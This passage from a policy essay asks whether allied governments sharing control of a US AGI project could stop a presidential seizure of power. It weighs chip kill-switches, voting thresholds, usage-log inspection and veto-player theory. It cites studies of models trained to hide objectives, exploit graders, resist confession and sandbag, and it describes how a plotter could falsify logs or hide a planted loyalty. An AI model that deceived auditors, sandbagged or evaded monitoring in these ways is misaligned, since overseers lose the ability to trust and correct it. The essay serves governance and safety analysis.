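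The allies would still control any finished models that the project had not yet decrypted and would have the data centres on their own territory. A president planning a seizure of power could therefore wait until the founders had approved a model good enough for his purpose. Split weights offer better protection against a company head, who would have to break into sealed hardware inside a guarded building without the government noticing and could not order the guards to help him.

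### Who may switch the machines off

A kill switch could in theory work even after the weights had escaped, because the model would still need chips to run on. Sending an "off" signal is unreliable, since someone who has seized a data centre can disconnect it from the network. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

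Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits. A circuit generates a random number and sends it out, and whoever holds the authorising key returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The licence lets the chip perform a fixed amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks an essential operation, such as addition. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the rest of the chip. Petrie calculates that even 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of a leading AI chip. He suggests that several parties might have to cooperate to issue a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise describes chips whose rules "a quorum of states" could set.

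Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop the machines, but a president who seized a data centre could also keep it running until the licences expired. The allies would also need to trust the chips. Petrie mainly considers the threat from a secret private group with perhaps a billion dollars, and treats a state with physical access as a harder case. The US government could order an American chip designer to add a hidden way to bypass the circuits. Allied experts could look for one by taking sample chips apart, as Petrie recommends.

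Nobody has built this system. Ansari rates off-switches inside chips as plausible but in need of research, and control shared among several governments as speculative, with no prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop comparable hardware and another four years to spread it widely. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

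The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to shut down the machines. MacAskill gives the leaders of all the founding members access to the switches but does not settle whether one may act alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight allies has a 5 per cent chance each year of ordering an unjustified shutdown, through error, domestic politics or false intelligence. If any ally may act alone, the chance of at least one unjustified shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. Requiring a second ally to agree reduces it to about 6 per cent.

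Requiring extra signatures also makes it harder to stop a real seizure of power. The table shows the probability that enough allies would act, assuming that each decides independently and has either a 50 or a 20 per cent chance of daring to do so.

| Allies who must agree | Wrongful shutdown in a year | Real power grab stopped, each ally 50% likely to act | Real power grab stopped, each ally 20% likely to act |
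|---|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 99.6% | 83% |
| Two | 6% | 96% | 50% |
| Three | 0.6% | 86% | 20% |
| Four | 0.04% | 64% | 6% |

A rule of two or three looks attractive if the allies are fairly bold, but if they are timid, even a rule of two loses half the protection. Real governments would not decide independently, because the same forged evidence could mislead several of them and the same American threat could frighten them all.

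Licences would increase the risk further. If six of the nine founders had to renew every licence, the chips would stop whenever four governments failed to respond, whatever the reason. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of shared control. Petrie warns that losing the keys would disable the chips permanently unless backups survived. The American president also leads a founding member, so under MacAskill's wording he would have access to the switches for the data centres in allied countries.

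In a footnote published by Forethought, MacAskill writes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this", and he offers a milder arrangement in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and may destroy its own. Allies could do this without shared keys if their chips were on their own soil, and none of them could shut down American machines by mistake. But if each country owned only the chips it hosted, a president who seized the American half would keep it. If the allies then destroyed their chips, he would have all the project's remaining computing power.

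## The case against: powerless, captured or obstructive allies

Sceptics think allies would fail to restrain an American president even if every lock and switch worked as designed. Allies may have no way to punish him for ignoring them. If they do have one, Washington may buy them off or frighten them out of using it. Or they may often use their rights on decisions unrelated to a seizure of power.

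Suppose a president tells the AGI project to train models that put his orders above the law. Powerless allies refuse consent, and he goes ahead anyway. Captured allies vote in favour. Obstructive allies have spent the past year blocking the release of a medical model until the developer promised jobs in their countries, but they never vote on this training because the president's staff treat it as an internal matter. More leverage would help a government that wants to resist, but a captured government would not use it, and an obstructive one might use it to demand more jobs.

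### Allies without leverage

A president who has stopped keeping his promises will respect an ally's veto only if he would lose something by overriding it. MacAskill's note for Forethought lists threats that allies could make to win a place in the project, from withholding chipmaking machines to closing their markets to American AI. He argues that these might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions and so would give up little by agreeing. But a president who needs obedient models to stay in power would give up a great deal by accepting a veto, so the threats that won allies the veto may not be strong enough to make him respect it.

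Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts in *The Moonshot* (2026) that economic pressure can bind the present American executive at all. He wrote the essay just after the June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and Americans also lost access to one of the models, Fable 5. Leicht says the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his account, it hardly considered its allies and did not intend to hurt them. He describes a president who claims supreme power over the executive branch, a Congress too paralysed to act, and decisions that depend on personal loyalty. He concludes that "No interdependence and rational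 economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration".

Leicht asks whether allies can rely on access to American AI and does not discuss a veto inside an American project, but his argument applies even more strongly to such a veto. Allies can threaten the American economy or American security, and these threats work on a government that puts those things first. A president who is trying to make himself impossible to remove may accept a poorer country to achieve that.

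Washington can also retaliate in other fields, which Leicht calls horizontal escalation. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that month that if allies displeased the United States over AI, it could impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or weaken Europe's defences, and nothing within AI policy would protect them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Yet *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, finds that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in talks on export controls, mainly because the United States could escalate elsewhere. Reed (2026), who conducted the interview, adds that the United States has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and exclude its allies.

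Allies could threaten to build their own AGI, but five American companies expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, and Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers could approach that. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. He thinks a broad coalition could afford it but probably won't try.

The argument that allies are powerless has gaps. guywj points out that allies have never seriously tried to pool their strengths in the AI supply chain, so nobody knows what they could achieve together. Leicht himself still recommends mutual dependence. He expects American companies with data centres in allied countries to lobby Washington on those countries' behalf, and thinks a small incentive can be enough to win an exemption. This is compatible with his doubts about allied power if small incentives sway officials on matters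 the president cares little about, which do not include his own hold on power.

### Allies that Washington wins over

A government that could block the United States may instead accept what Washington offers for its silence, if it values that more. Leicht describes how this could happen to a group of countries building their own frontier AI. The United States could offer one member, perhaps Britain, huge investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He also thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join such a group reliably, given their relations with Washington and their need for its security guarantees.

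All three would be founding members under MacAskill's plan. If a president won them over, he would need only two of the other five allies to pass a major decision. Refusing consent inside an American project is a milder step than building a rival to it, so the three might be more willing to resist than Leicht expects. But a president with AGI could also make them more tempting offers.

The project's terms would add to the pressure. Besides their share of the profits, members would gain the right to buy advanced chips. After a few years, an ally might count on the income for its budget, and its hospitals and armed forces might rely on the project's models. Confronting the president would put all this at risk, so its government might hold back even without being threatened. Officials posted to the project might also adopt their American colleagues' view of it, especially if they relied on those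 colleagues to explain what the models could do.

### Allies that obstruct the wrong decisions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that many international organisations are slow and may be unable to run a competitive AGI project. He expects that if AI improves very quickly, formal rules will not keep up and leaders will have to rely on their own judgement, as military commanders do in the field. A project that has to wait for six governments to agree could fail to close a security hole in time.

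Allies would also have ordinary reasons to refuse. Governments often link unrelated issues in negotiations. Leicht recalls that in December 2025 the United States brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. An ally with a veto could likewise hold up a model until it got a better trade agreement.

The more serious complaint is that a veto restrains presidents who respect the agreement, while one who is preparing to seize power can keep the dangerous work away from the board or call it routine. Supporters can answer that if an honest president regularly consults the board, it is easier to notice when a successor stops. They can also defend some of the delay that consultation causes by citing MacAskill, who thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during a very rapid advance in AI could be hugely valuable.

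### How allies could be both obstructive and powerless

It is hard to argue both that allies cannot affect American decisions and that they would delay them. Allies can cause delay only if Washington does not override every inconvenient refusal, and a refusal that holds up something the president badly wants gives them some leverage.

An allied veto could be both obstructive and powerless, in different circumstances. In ordinary times, an American government may honour a veto out of respect for the law or concern for its reputation, so a refusal causes delay even when allies threaten nothing. Those motives disappear during a seizure of power, leaving allies with only their leverage. Allies may also lose leverage over time as the project comes to need them less. The veto's effect depends on whom the allies are refusing, because Washington could force a company head to respect a veto that a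 president would ignore. In the worst case, the veto would cause years of delay and then fail in the crisis it was meant for.

It is harder for an ally to be both captured and obstructive, though it could haggle over every contract and still give way on whatever mattered most to the president.

### Doubts about any joint project

Some critics object to joint projects for reasons that have little to do with a coup. These projects are often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging the leading AI companies would be much harder than creating a new institution, partly because their chief executives would resist. It prefers a treaty limiting dangerous AI, followed by an international body to verify compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which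 also proposes a US-led allied partnership, describes such an agency, which could eventually send auditors into data centres to run tests. The auditors would have no vote, but they could in principle look for secret loyalties without the companies having to merge.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. The same might happen with a project run by a smaller coalition. Its managers could then escape the control of both the American government and the allies, and they would pose the same threat as a rogue company head, but with far greater resources.

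### Keeping several developers

If merging the companies creates the danger, the simplest remedy is to keep them separate. Davidson and Hadshar tend to favor this approach in their 2024 paper for Forethought. It would preserve restraints that a merger would remove, such as rivals' ability to audit one another's models. This protection does not depend on foreign officials, and a president cannot end it by leaving a treaty.

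Forethought's paper on coups recommends something like a domestic veto, in the form of contracts between AI companies and the government that let either side refuse particularly dangerous projects or deployments. It describes such contracts as relatively easy to introduce. If the government centralises development anyway, the paper recommends a partnership with private companies rather than nationalisation, with several organisations selling access to the resulting models.

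The main weakness is that every American company answers to the same president. Competition makes companies attentive to their customers, and the government is a very large one. If one company refuses to build what a president wants, he can go to a less scrupulous rival. Anthropic did refuse in February 2026, and the president then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The staff of a state laboratory might have found it harder to refuse. The coups paper accepts that a serious risk would remain even with several similarly capable companies.

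Keeping several developers also means giving up the slower race and tighter security that a merger might bring. Davidson and Hadshar think that regulation could limit racing, and that competition may push companies to build safer systems and scrutinise their rivals' systems. The arrangement might not last, because if one company automates AI research first and pulls far ahead, the others may no longer be able to audit its models.

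### Foreign shareholders instead of foreign vetoes

Bostrom's "open global investment" model would give foreigners a stake in AGI by letting people and governments all over the world buy shares, through the stock market, in the private companies developing it. The host government, presumably the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom considers this close to the present situation and takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several.

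The company and the government would each hold significant power, an arrangement he calls "a kind of dual veto". Influential people in America and abroad would have money in the company, which would give them a personal reason to resist its seizure. American law would also help them more than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute that contradicts it, which leaves the other countries with no legal remedy in the United States. But the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce it.

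But property law protects the owners of a company, and a president can misuse the company's products without taking it from them. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act already lets the government force companies to accept its orders and prioritize them. Shareholders might profit from orders for obedient models. When the government does take property, a court may award only money, long after the fact. The US army seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded the tribe $100 million, which it has refused because it wants the land.

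Foreign shareholders may also have little say in what the company does. The federal committee that reviews foreign investment can cap their holdings or restrict their votes. In Bostrom's example, the general public gets shares with one vote each, while founders might get shares with 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares and the public held the rest, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers the figures only as an illustration and wants votes to be widely distributed, but such a company would do little to restrain its own head. He also thinks that very fast progress may require unusually close ties between the company and the government, perhaps with officials working inside the company. Each would then be less able to check the other.

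An optional part of Bostrom's plan includes a foreign veto. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages. However, Bostrom intends the veto to protect investors' rights, and a president could destroy American democracy without breaching any investor's contract.

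### The questions that divide the two camps

Supporters and sceptics can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether allies would stop it. Their disagreement comes down to six questions, five of them about the allies:

1. **Would allies see the danger?** Supporters expect foreign experts with access to the models to notice tampering or unexplained use. Sceptics expect a plotter to control what those experts can see, and some abuses of power look lawful until it is too late.
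2. **Could their veto reach it?** A veto covers decisions that someone brings to the board. A president may need nothing from the board if he already has a capable model and people willing to misuse it.
3. **Would the right survive?** Allies might have to use their rights after Washington had stopped needing their help.
4. **Would allies stay independent?** Their leaders do not owe their offices to the president, but their countries may owe him their defence and much of their computing power.
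5. **Would a refusal hurt?** If the president breaks the agreement, allies have to impose a cost that he cares about more than staying in power, or that people around him will not accept.

An allied veto works fully only if the answer to all five questions is yes. If each independently had a four-in-five chance of a yes, the chance of five yeses would be about one in three. But the answers are linked, since an ally with strong leverage is also harder to capture. An imperfect veto could also help, because a would-be autocrat might give up if he thought he had a one-in-three chance of failing.

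The sixth question is whether American institutions would be a better safeguard than allies. Congress, the courts and the armed forces have a lawful role in the dispute, and a president cannot dismiss them as foreigners. But he appoints judges and generals, leads a party in Congress, and may one day be able to replace reluctant officials with AI. If these institutions can stop him without help, a foreign veto adds little but delay. If they have already failed, allies would face a president whom nobody at home can restrain. Allied participation is most useful between those extremes, when a warning or refusal from abroad could give Americans evidence or time they would otherwise lack.

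## Whether allied overseers would see a power grab in time

An ally can refuse consent only to what it knows about. The evidence it would need depends on how a plotter plans to take power, and much of it is in the records of how people trained and used the AI models rather than in the models themselves.

### What overseers would need to observe

| Risk factor | What an overseer would have to observe | What tests of a finished model could reveal |
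|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | The training data and instructions that settle whose orders prevail; which military units and agencies use the model | Whether the model obeys an unlawful order in a staged scenario |
| Secret loyalty | Training data, code and a record of every change to the weights, going back to earlier models | The loyalty itself, if testers come across whatever triggers it |
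| Exclusive access | Who uses unreleased models and for what; how the project spends its computing power | How capable the model is, if the project hands it over |

Outside testing is best at measuring what a model can do. It reveals almost nothing about who is using the model, and outsiders can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will appear first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. It recommends that companies limit who may use such systems and tell selected outsiders, including government agencies, what a system can do before staff start using it. An allied overseer could ask for the same information, along with logs of what people asked the models to do.

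A plotter might falsify the logs, so inspectors would want to compare them with the computing power consumed. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, or 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the logged jobs add up to 2 million, inspectors can ask whether the other 400,000 chip-hours went unused or were spent training a secret model. But changing an existing model's loyalty might take very little computing power. A job on 500 chips for two days would use 24,000 chip-hours, half a per cent of the site's capacity over that time, and could pass for a routine experiment.

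Military use of AI would be harder for allied overseers to track, because armed forces keep many deployments secret. An inspector posted to an AI laboratory might see the army receive a model without learning which weapons it ended up in.

### What Britain's testers can see

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, is the closest thing today to a foreign overseer. It tests American models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that changing this would take legislation. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That might persuade a company, but the law would not apply to a model that an American government project never offered for sale.

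AISI's testers are good at their work. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest cyberattack exercise it had designed, a simulated company network holding sensitive research. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the exercise, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. Both models carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen a model do before. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-guarded ministry. AISI nevertheless considers the result a lower bound on the models' abilities and thinks they can probably do more.

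A government with this information knows that whoever controls such a model has a dangerous tool, but not whether an official is using a better model in private. A model also passed the exercise the first time AISI used it, and an exercise that all the best models pass cannot show which of them is strongest.

A finding by AISI does not stop a release. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June 2026. A member of the House of Lords said in a debate a few days later that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had launched them anyway (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister did not dispute the account and answered that existing regulators should handle the risks in their own sectors.

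### Who can end the access

AISI lost access to those two models under the June restrictions, which shut out everyone else abroad as well, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions by letter, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented for AI models. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been no interagency review of the restrictions and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

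AISI's difficulties continued after the department lifted the controls. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI a chance to test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Reports later that month said a White House office had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

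Britain lobbied, and Washington gave way after 17 days. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

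Within four months, a company chose to leave AISI out, a department excluded it by letter, and the White House did so with a request. A president who wanted to keep models from the British testers would not need a new law. The American reviewers who see models first are also close to the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that the White House had recently asked the main federal testing centre to report to it informally. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

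Whether cutting off an overseer would itself serve as an alarm depends on how often access lapses for innocent reasons. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any half-year that someone in power is preparing a takeover and will shut the allies out. If access also lapses for ordinary reasons in 30 per cent of half-years, an interruption raises the chance of a plot to only about 3 per cent. If ordinary lapses happened in 2 per cent of half-years, the same interruption would raise it to about 34 per cent. After the summer of 2026, a British minister who learned that AISI had lost access again would have good reason to suspect a quarrel about cybersecurity.

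### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Testers check whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a network, by trying hard to make the model use it. An auditor looking for secret loyalties, however, has to find out what the model would do for one particular person, in circumstances that the auditor has to guess. Failing to find a loyalty is weak evidence that there is none. If a model reveals its loyalty in response to one prompt in a billion, an auditor who tries a million random prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it.

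Auditors can sometimes discover a model's hidden objective, especially if they have access to its training records. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. But the training data included documents describing the errors, which gave the successful teams a strong clue. A plotter who controlled the records could delete such documents before an inspection.

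*AuditBench* (2026) covered a wider range of cases, using 56 models built with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to a country, and trained not to confess when asked. The researchers gave an AI investigator different tools for finding these behaviours. It did best with tools that generated many varied questions for the suspect model, which is encouraging for an ally without access to the weights. However, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and someone planting a real loyalty would choose the method that is hardest for auditors to detect. More intensive training against confession also made the behaviour harder to find.

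In a study by AISI researchers, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Further training did bring out the models' full abilities, but an outside tester can retrain a model only if the developer allows it.

In these experiments, researchers took models weaker than an AGI and planted flaws in them for auditors to find. Nobody has shown whether auditors can find a loyalty that a well-resourced developer has spent months hiding.

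The access such an audit needs is becoming available, though to private organisations. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit four outside evaluators to its laboratories. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they will receive source code, training data, access to monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training, as their work requires. One of them, Apollo Research, where most of the team behind *AI Behind Closed Doors* worked, will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". That is close to a loyalty audit, but it does not cover the case an ally would most want to check, in which the head of the company has planted the loyalty and the model is doing what its developer intended. Auditors would have to examine whether the model favours its own makers, while depending on the people under suspicion for access.

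### Full knowledge and concurrence in Australia

Australia has lived with a similar problem for more than half a century, because it hosts American military facilities whose work is secret. On the night of 24 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, officials meeting at the White House put American forces around the world on higher alert because they feared that Soviet troops would intervene. The forces relayed the order through North West Cape, a naval radio station in Western Australia. Nobody told Prime Minister Gough Whitlam's government beforehand, although the station might have drawn a Soviet attack.

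The alert came four days after President Nixon had forced the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. When reporters asked Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, whether the president's troubles at home had prompted the alert, he said they had not. Hosting the station gave Australian ministers no evidence of their own to judge whether that was true.

In 1974 the United States and Australia agreed to make North West Cape a joint facility. Australian governments later adopted the rule that American activities at such sites must have Australia's "full knowledge and concurrence". The rule covers Pine Gap, the satellite intelligence station near Alice Springs, where Australians work alongside Americans. The 1973 alert happened before the rule was adopted, so it did not breach the rule.

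Stephen Smith, then Australia's defence minister, explained the terms "full knowledge" and "concurrence" to parliament in 2013. Full knowledge means Australia understands in detail every capability and activity on its territory. Concurrence means it approves a capability's presence for agreed purposes, without approving each of the facility's tasks. Because the work is secret, outsiders have to take ministers' word that the Americans keep to these terms.

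An AGI project could copy the arrangement by including allied staff. They would learn which models existed and what each was for, so they would know more than Whitlam's ministers knew about the alert. But an ally might understand a model thoroughly and approve it for military planning without ever learning that the president had asked it how to arrest his opponents. Australia also hosts the existing sites, so it can close one or refuse to renew an agreement. In an American data centre, American officials would decide which rooms the Australians could enter.

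### Whether a warning could arrive in time

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how fast the US government and its allies can act. The Commerce Department's June order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched off both models worldwide within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. When AISI lost access in September, one allied government needed 17 days to get an urgent and fairly simple request granted. Under MacAskill's plan, four founders would have to agree to block a decision, and they would be weighing an accusation against the president of the United States.

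How much could change in 17 days depends on how much AI research AI is doing by then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what might happen once AI does all of it. It estimates about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. These figures come from a simple model with very uncertain inputs. If the project moved at three times today's pace while everyone else stayed at today's pace, its lead would grow by 34 days during the 17 days the allies spent deciding. At ten times today's pace, its lead would grow by about five months.

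A delay before anyone notices could do far more harm. Suppose insiders use a new model for six months before an outside tester sees it. If the project advanced at three times today's pace, it would gain a year on everyone else in that time, and at ten times the pace it would gain four and a half years. Allies would therefore gain more from seeing models when internal use begins than from speeding up their cabinet meetings. At present they cannot be sure when they will get to see a model. In September 2026 advocacy groups were still urging the president, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish his framework for reviewing frontier models.

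The last stage of a seizure of power may take only a night, as the 1973 alert did. Allied cabinets could not meet, examine technical evidence and reach agreement in that time, so they would have to settle their response in advance. For example, they might agree that every allied government will notify the leaders of both parties in Congress and withhold its part of the key to any new model if the usage logs stop arriving for 48 hours. Such a rule would avoid days of argument, but it would be practical only if Washington had stopped interrupting allies' access for ordinary reasons.

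## What a foreign veto can block, and what it costs

An ally that learns of a dangerous plan in time can refuse its consent, but refusing stops the plan only if it can't be carried out without that consent. Political scientists have a simple theory of when a veto changes an outcome, which explains which allies would restrain a president and which of his actions they could not block.

### The policies that can pass

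*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, and Tsebelis calls the set of such policies the winset. Adding a veto player shrinks the winset if that player rejects some of the policies in it, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It can never enlarge the winset, because the existing players must still agree to any change.

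Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how freely the president and his officials may use AGI within the United States. At 0 they may not use it at all, and at 10 they may use it on anyone for any purpose. Each player has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. The status quo is 3, the president's ideal is 9, and Congress, treated as a single body, has an ideal of 5.

The president prefers any policy above 3 to the status quo. Congress's ideal is 2 points from the status quo, so it prefers policies less than 2 points from that ideal, which are those between 3 and 7. Any policy in that range can therefore pass.

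The effect of giving an ally a veto depends on the ally's ideal policy. If its ideal is 6, it will accept anything between 3 and 9. That includes everything the president and Congress could agree on, so its veto changes nothing. If its ideal is 4, it will accept only policies between 3 and 5, which halves the range of possible agreements. If its ideal is 2, it will reject every move upwards and the others will reject every move downwards, so the status quo stays.

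| Who must agree | What can replace a status quo of 3 | What can replace a status quo of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| President (9) and Congress (5) | Anything between 3 and 7 | Nothing |
| The same, and an ally at 6 | Anything between 3 and 7 | Nothing |
| The same, and an ally at 4 | Anything between 3 and 5 | Nothing |
| The same, and an ally at 2 | Nothing | Nothing |

The ally at 6 is what Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls an "absorbed" veto player, one whose veto is redundant. On a single scale, any player between two existing veto players is absorbed. A player prefers a new policy to the old one when his ideal is on the new policy's side of the midpoint between the two policies. If the president and Congress are both on that side, so is everyone between them.

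An ally therefore restrains the president only if it is stricter than Congress about what he may do at home. It is not enough for the ally to be a democracy. Tsebelis quotes James Madison's similar point in the *Federalist Papers* that "sinister combinations" become less likely the more the two chambers of Congress differ.

An allied veto becomes more valuable if Congress aligns with the president. Suppose elections move Congress from 5 to 8. Congress and the president will now both accept anything above 3, so the domestic limit of 7 disappears. An ally at 5 now restores that limit, though its veto would have added nothing when Congress was also at 5.

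With several allies, the voting rule decides whose view matters. Under MacAskill's plan, four of the eight allied founders can block a major decision, so a proposal needs the support of the fourth-strictest ally. If the eight stand at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, the ally at 4 is decisive, and policies between 3 and 5 can pass. With its own veto, the ally at 1 would have blocked everything.

Who writes the proposal also matters, because the proposer can choose any outcome in the winset, the set of outcomes that could pass. If the president makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to Congress, he can get almost 7. If Congress makes the offer, it will choose 5. Adding the ally at 4 moves the outcome 2 points away from the president in the first case and hardly changes it in the second. If the United States ran a project from day to day, American managers would probably draft most proposals, so a strict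 ally could make a real difference.

Governments care about more than one issue, so absorption is less common than the example suggests. An ally's position on domestic surveillance might fall between those of the president and Congress, yet the ally might also want a bigger share of the project's contracts than either would give it. It could then refuse a proposal because of the contracts, even if it had no objection on grounds of liberty. The theory therefore partly supports the complaint that allies would obstruct the wrong decisions.

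### When the president moves first

So far the president has asked before acting. Suppose instead that he uses his own authority to move practice from 3 to 8, perhaps by ordering agencies to apply an approved model to new purposes. The status quo is now 8. Congress would accept anything between 2 and 8, but the president will accept only changes above 8, so they cannot agree on any change. As the last column of the table shows, giving an ally a veto as well makes no difference, even if the ally is strict, because nobody is asking for its approval.

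A veto therefore restrains only acts that need permission. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, explain why American presidents need permission less often than the Constitution might suggest. Presidents can make what amounts to new law through executive orders, proclamations, national security directives and agreements with foreign governments that never go to the Senate. Examples include freeing the slaves and desegregating the armed forces, but also interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War. An ally with a veto over legislation would have had no bill to veto in any of these cases.

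Moe and Howell trace the president's power to act alone to gaps in the Constitution, which gives him "the executive power" without defining it. He runs the government, knows more about it than Congress does, and can act without notice, leaving Congress to respond after the fact. To reverse him, members must assemble majorities in both chambers, while he needs to stop the bill at only one of many stages. Members also answer to constituents who may care about the effects of an order but not about who had the right to issue it.

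Congress can still override a presidential veto with two-thirds of each chamber, and Moe and Howell include this in a simple model. The outcome depends on the position of the member whose vote decides whether the override succeeds. If that member is at 7 and the president moves practice to 8, Congress can override his veto and bring practice down to just above 6. A president who foresees this will stop at 7, where the deciding member no longer wants to bring practice down. He still gains by acting first, because Congress would have written a law at 5. If slightly more than a third of one chamber is content with 8, he can keep 8.

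In practice, a president may be safer than the model implies, because it leaves out some of the ways in which Congress is slow and divided. At the time of the article, Congress had overridden only about 7 per cent of presidential vetoes. But Moe and Howell had not yet tested their theory on comprehensive data, and they expected presidents to be somewhat cautious, since overreaching creates opponents who can damage the rest of their plans. *The Dual Executive* adds that presidents sometimes issue orders to carry out what the legislature wanted. Acting alone therefore doesn't prove that a president is grabbing power, which is one reason allies might hesitate to treat it that way.

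The executive branch's restrictions on Anthropic and on the British testers in 2026 fit the theory well. None of them needed a vote in Congress, and an allied veto over a list of major project decisions would have applied to none of them unless the list had covered such orders.

A US president can also avoid a veto by choosing another procedure. Tsebelis describes how France's right-wing parliamentary majority tried to legislate by government ordinance while François Mitterrand, a political opponent, was president. Ordinances needed his signature, and he refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. Managers of an AGI project could similarly avoid a veto over deployment by using a model internally without calling it a deployment.

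### Vetoes that protect the wrong thing

Tsebelis takes no position on whether it is good for a government to find change difficult. The answer depends on the current policy, since vetoes protect bad policies as well as good ones. Suppose the president who moved practice to 8 leaves office, and his successor wants to restore the old limits and has an ideal of 4. The successor and Congress would both accept anything between 2 and 8. But if an ally whose ideal is 9 must also agree, perhaps because its leader uses the same models in the same way at home, the old president's policy stays in force. An agreement could prevent this by requiring allied consent only to loosen the limits, so that the United States could tighten them alone.

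They could also deal with the *fait accompli* by changing the default outcome, which is what happens when nobody agrees. Tsebelis notes in a footnote that the winset, strictly speaking, depends on this default, which is usually but not always the status quo. Suppose the project's rules say that every permission to use AGI in domestic security lapses after six months, and that practice returns to 3 unless all the veto players renew the permission. A president who has moved to 8 must then ask them for renewal. Because refusal would now return practice to 3 instead of leaving it at 8, Congress will accept nothing above 7, and an ally at 4 will accept nothing above 5.

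When permission expires, the president has to find the votes to renew it, but expiry doesn't force him to comply if he fails. If the models keep running after permission lapses, he is back at 8 and in open breach of the agreement. Congress, the press and his own officials would recognise that more easily than a gradual expansion of uses approved long ago. He would also need people to go along with the breach, although fewer of them if AI does the work.

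### How allies vetted bombing targets over Kosovo

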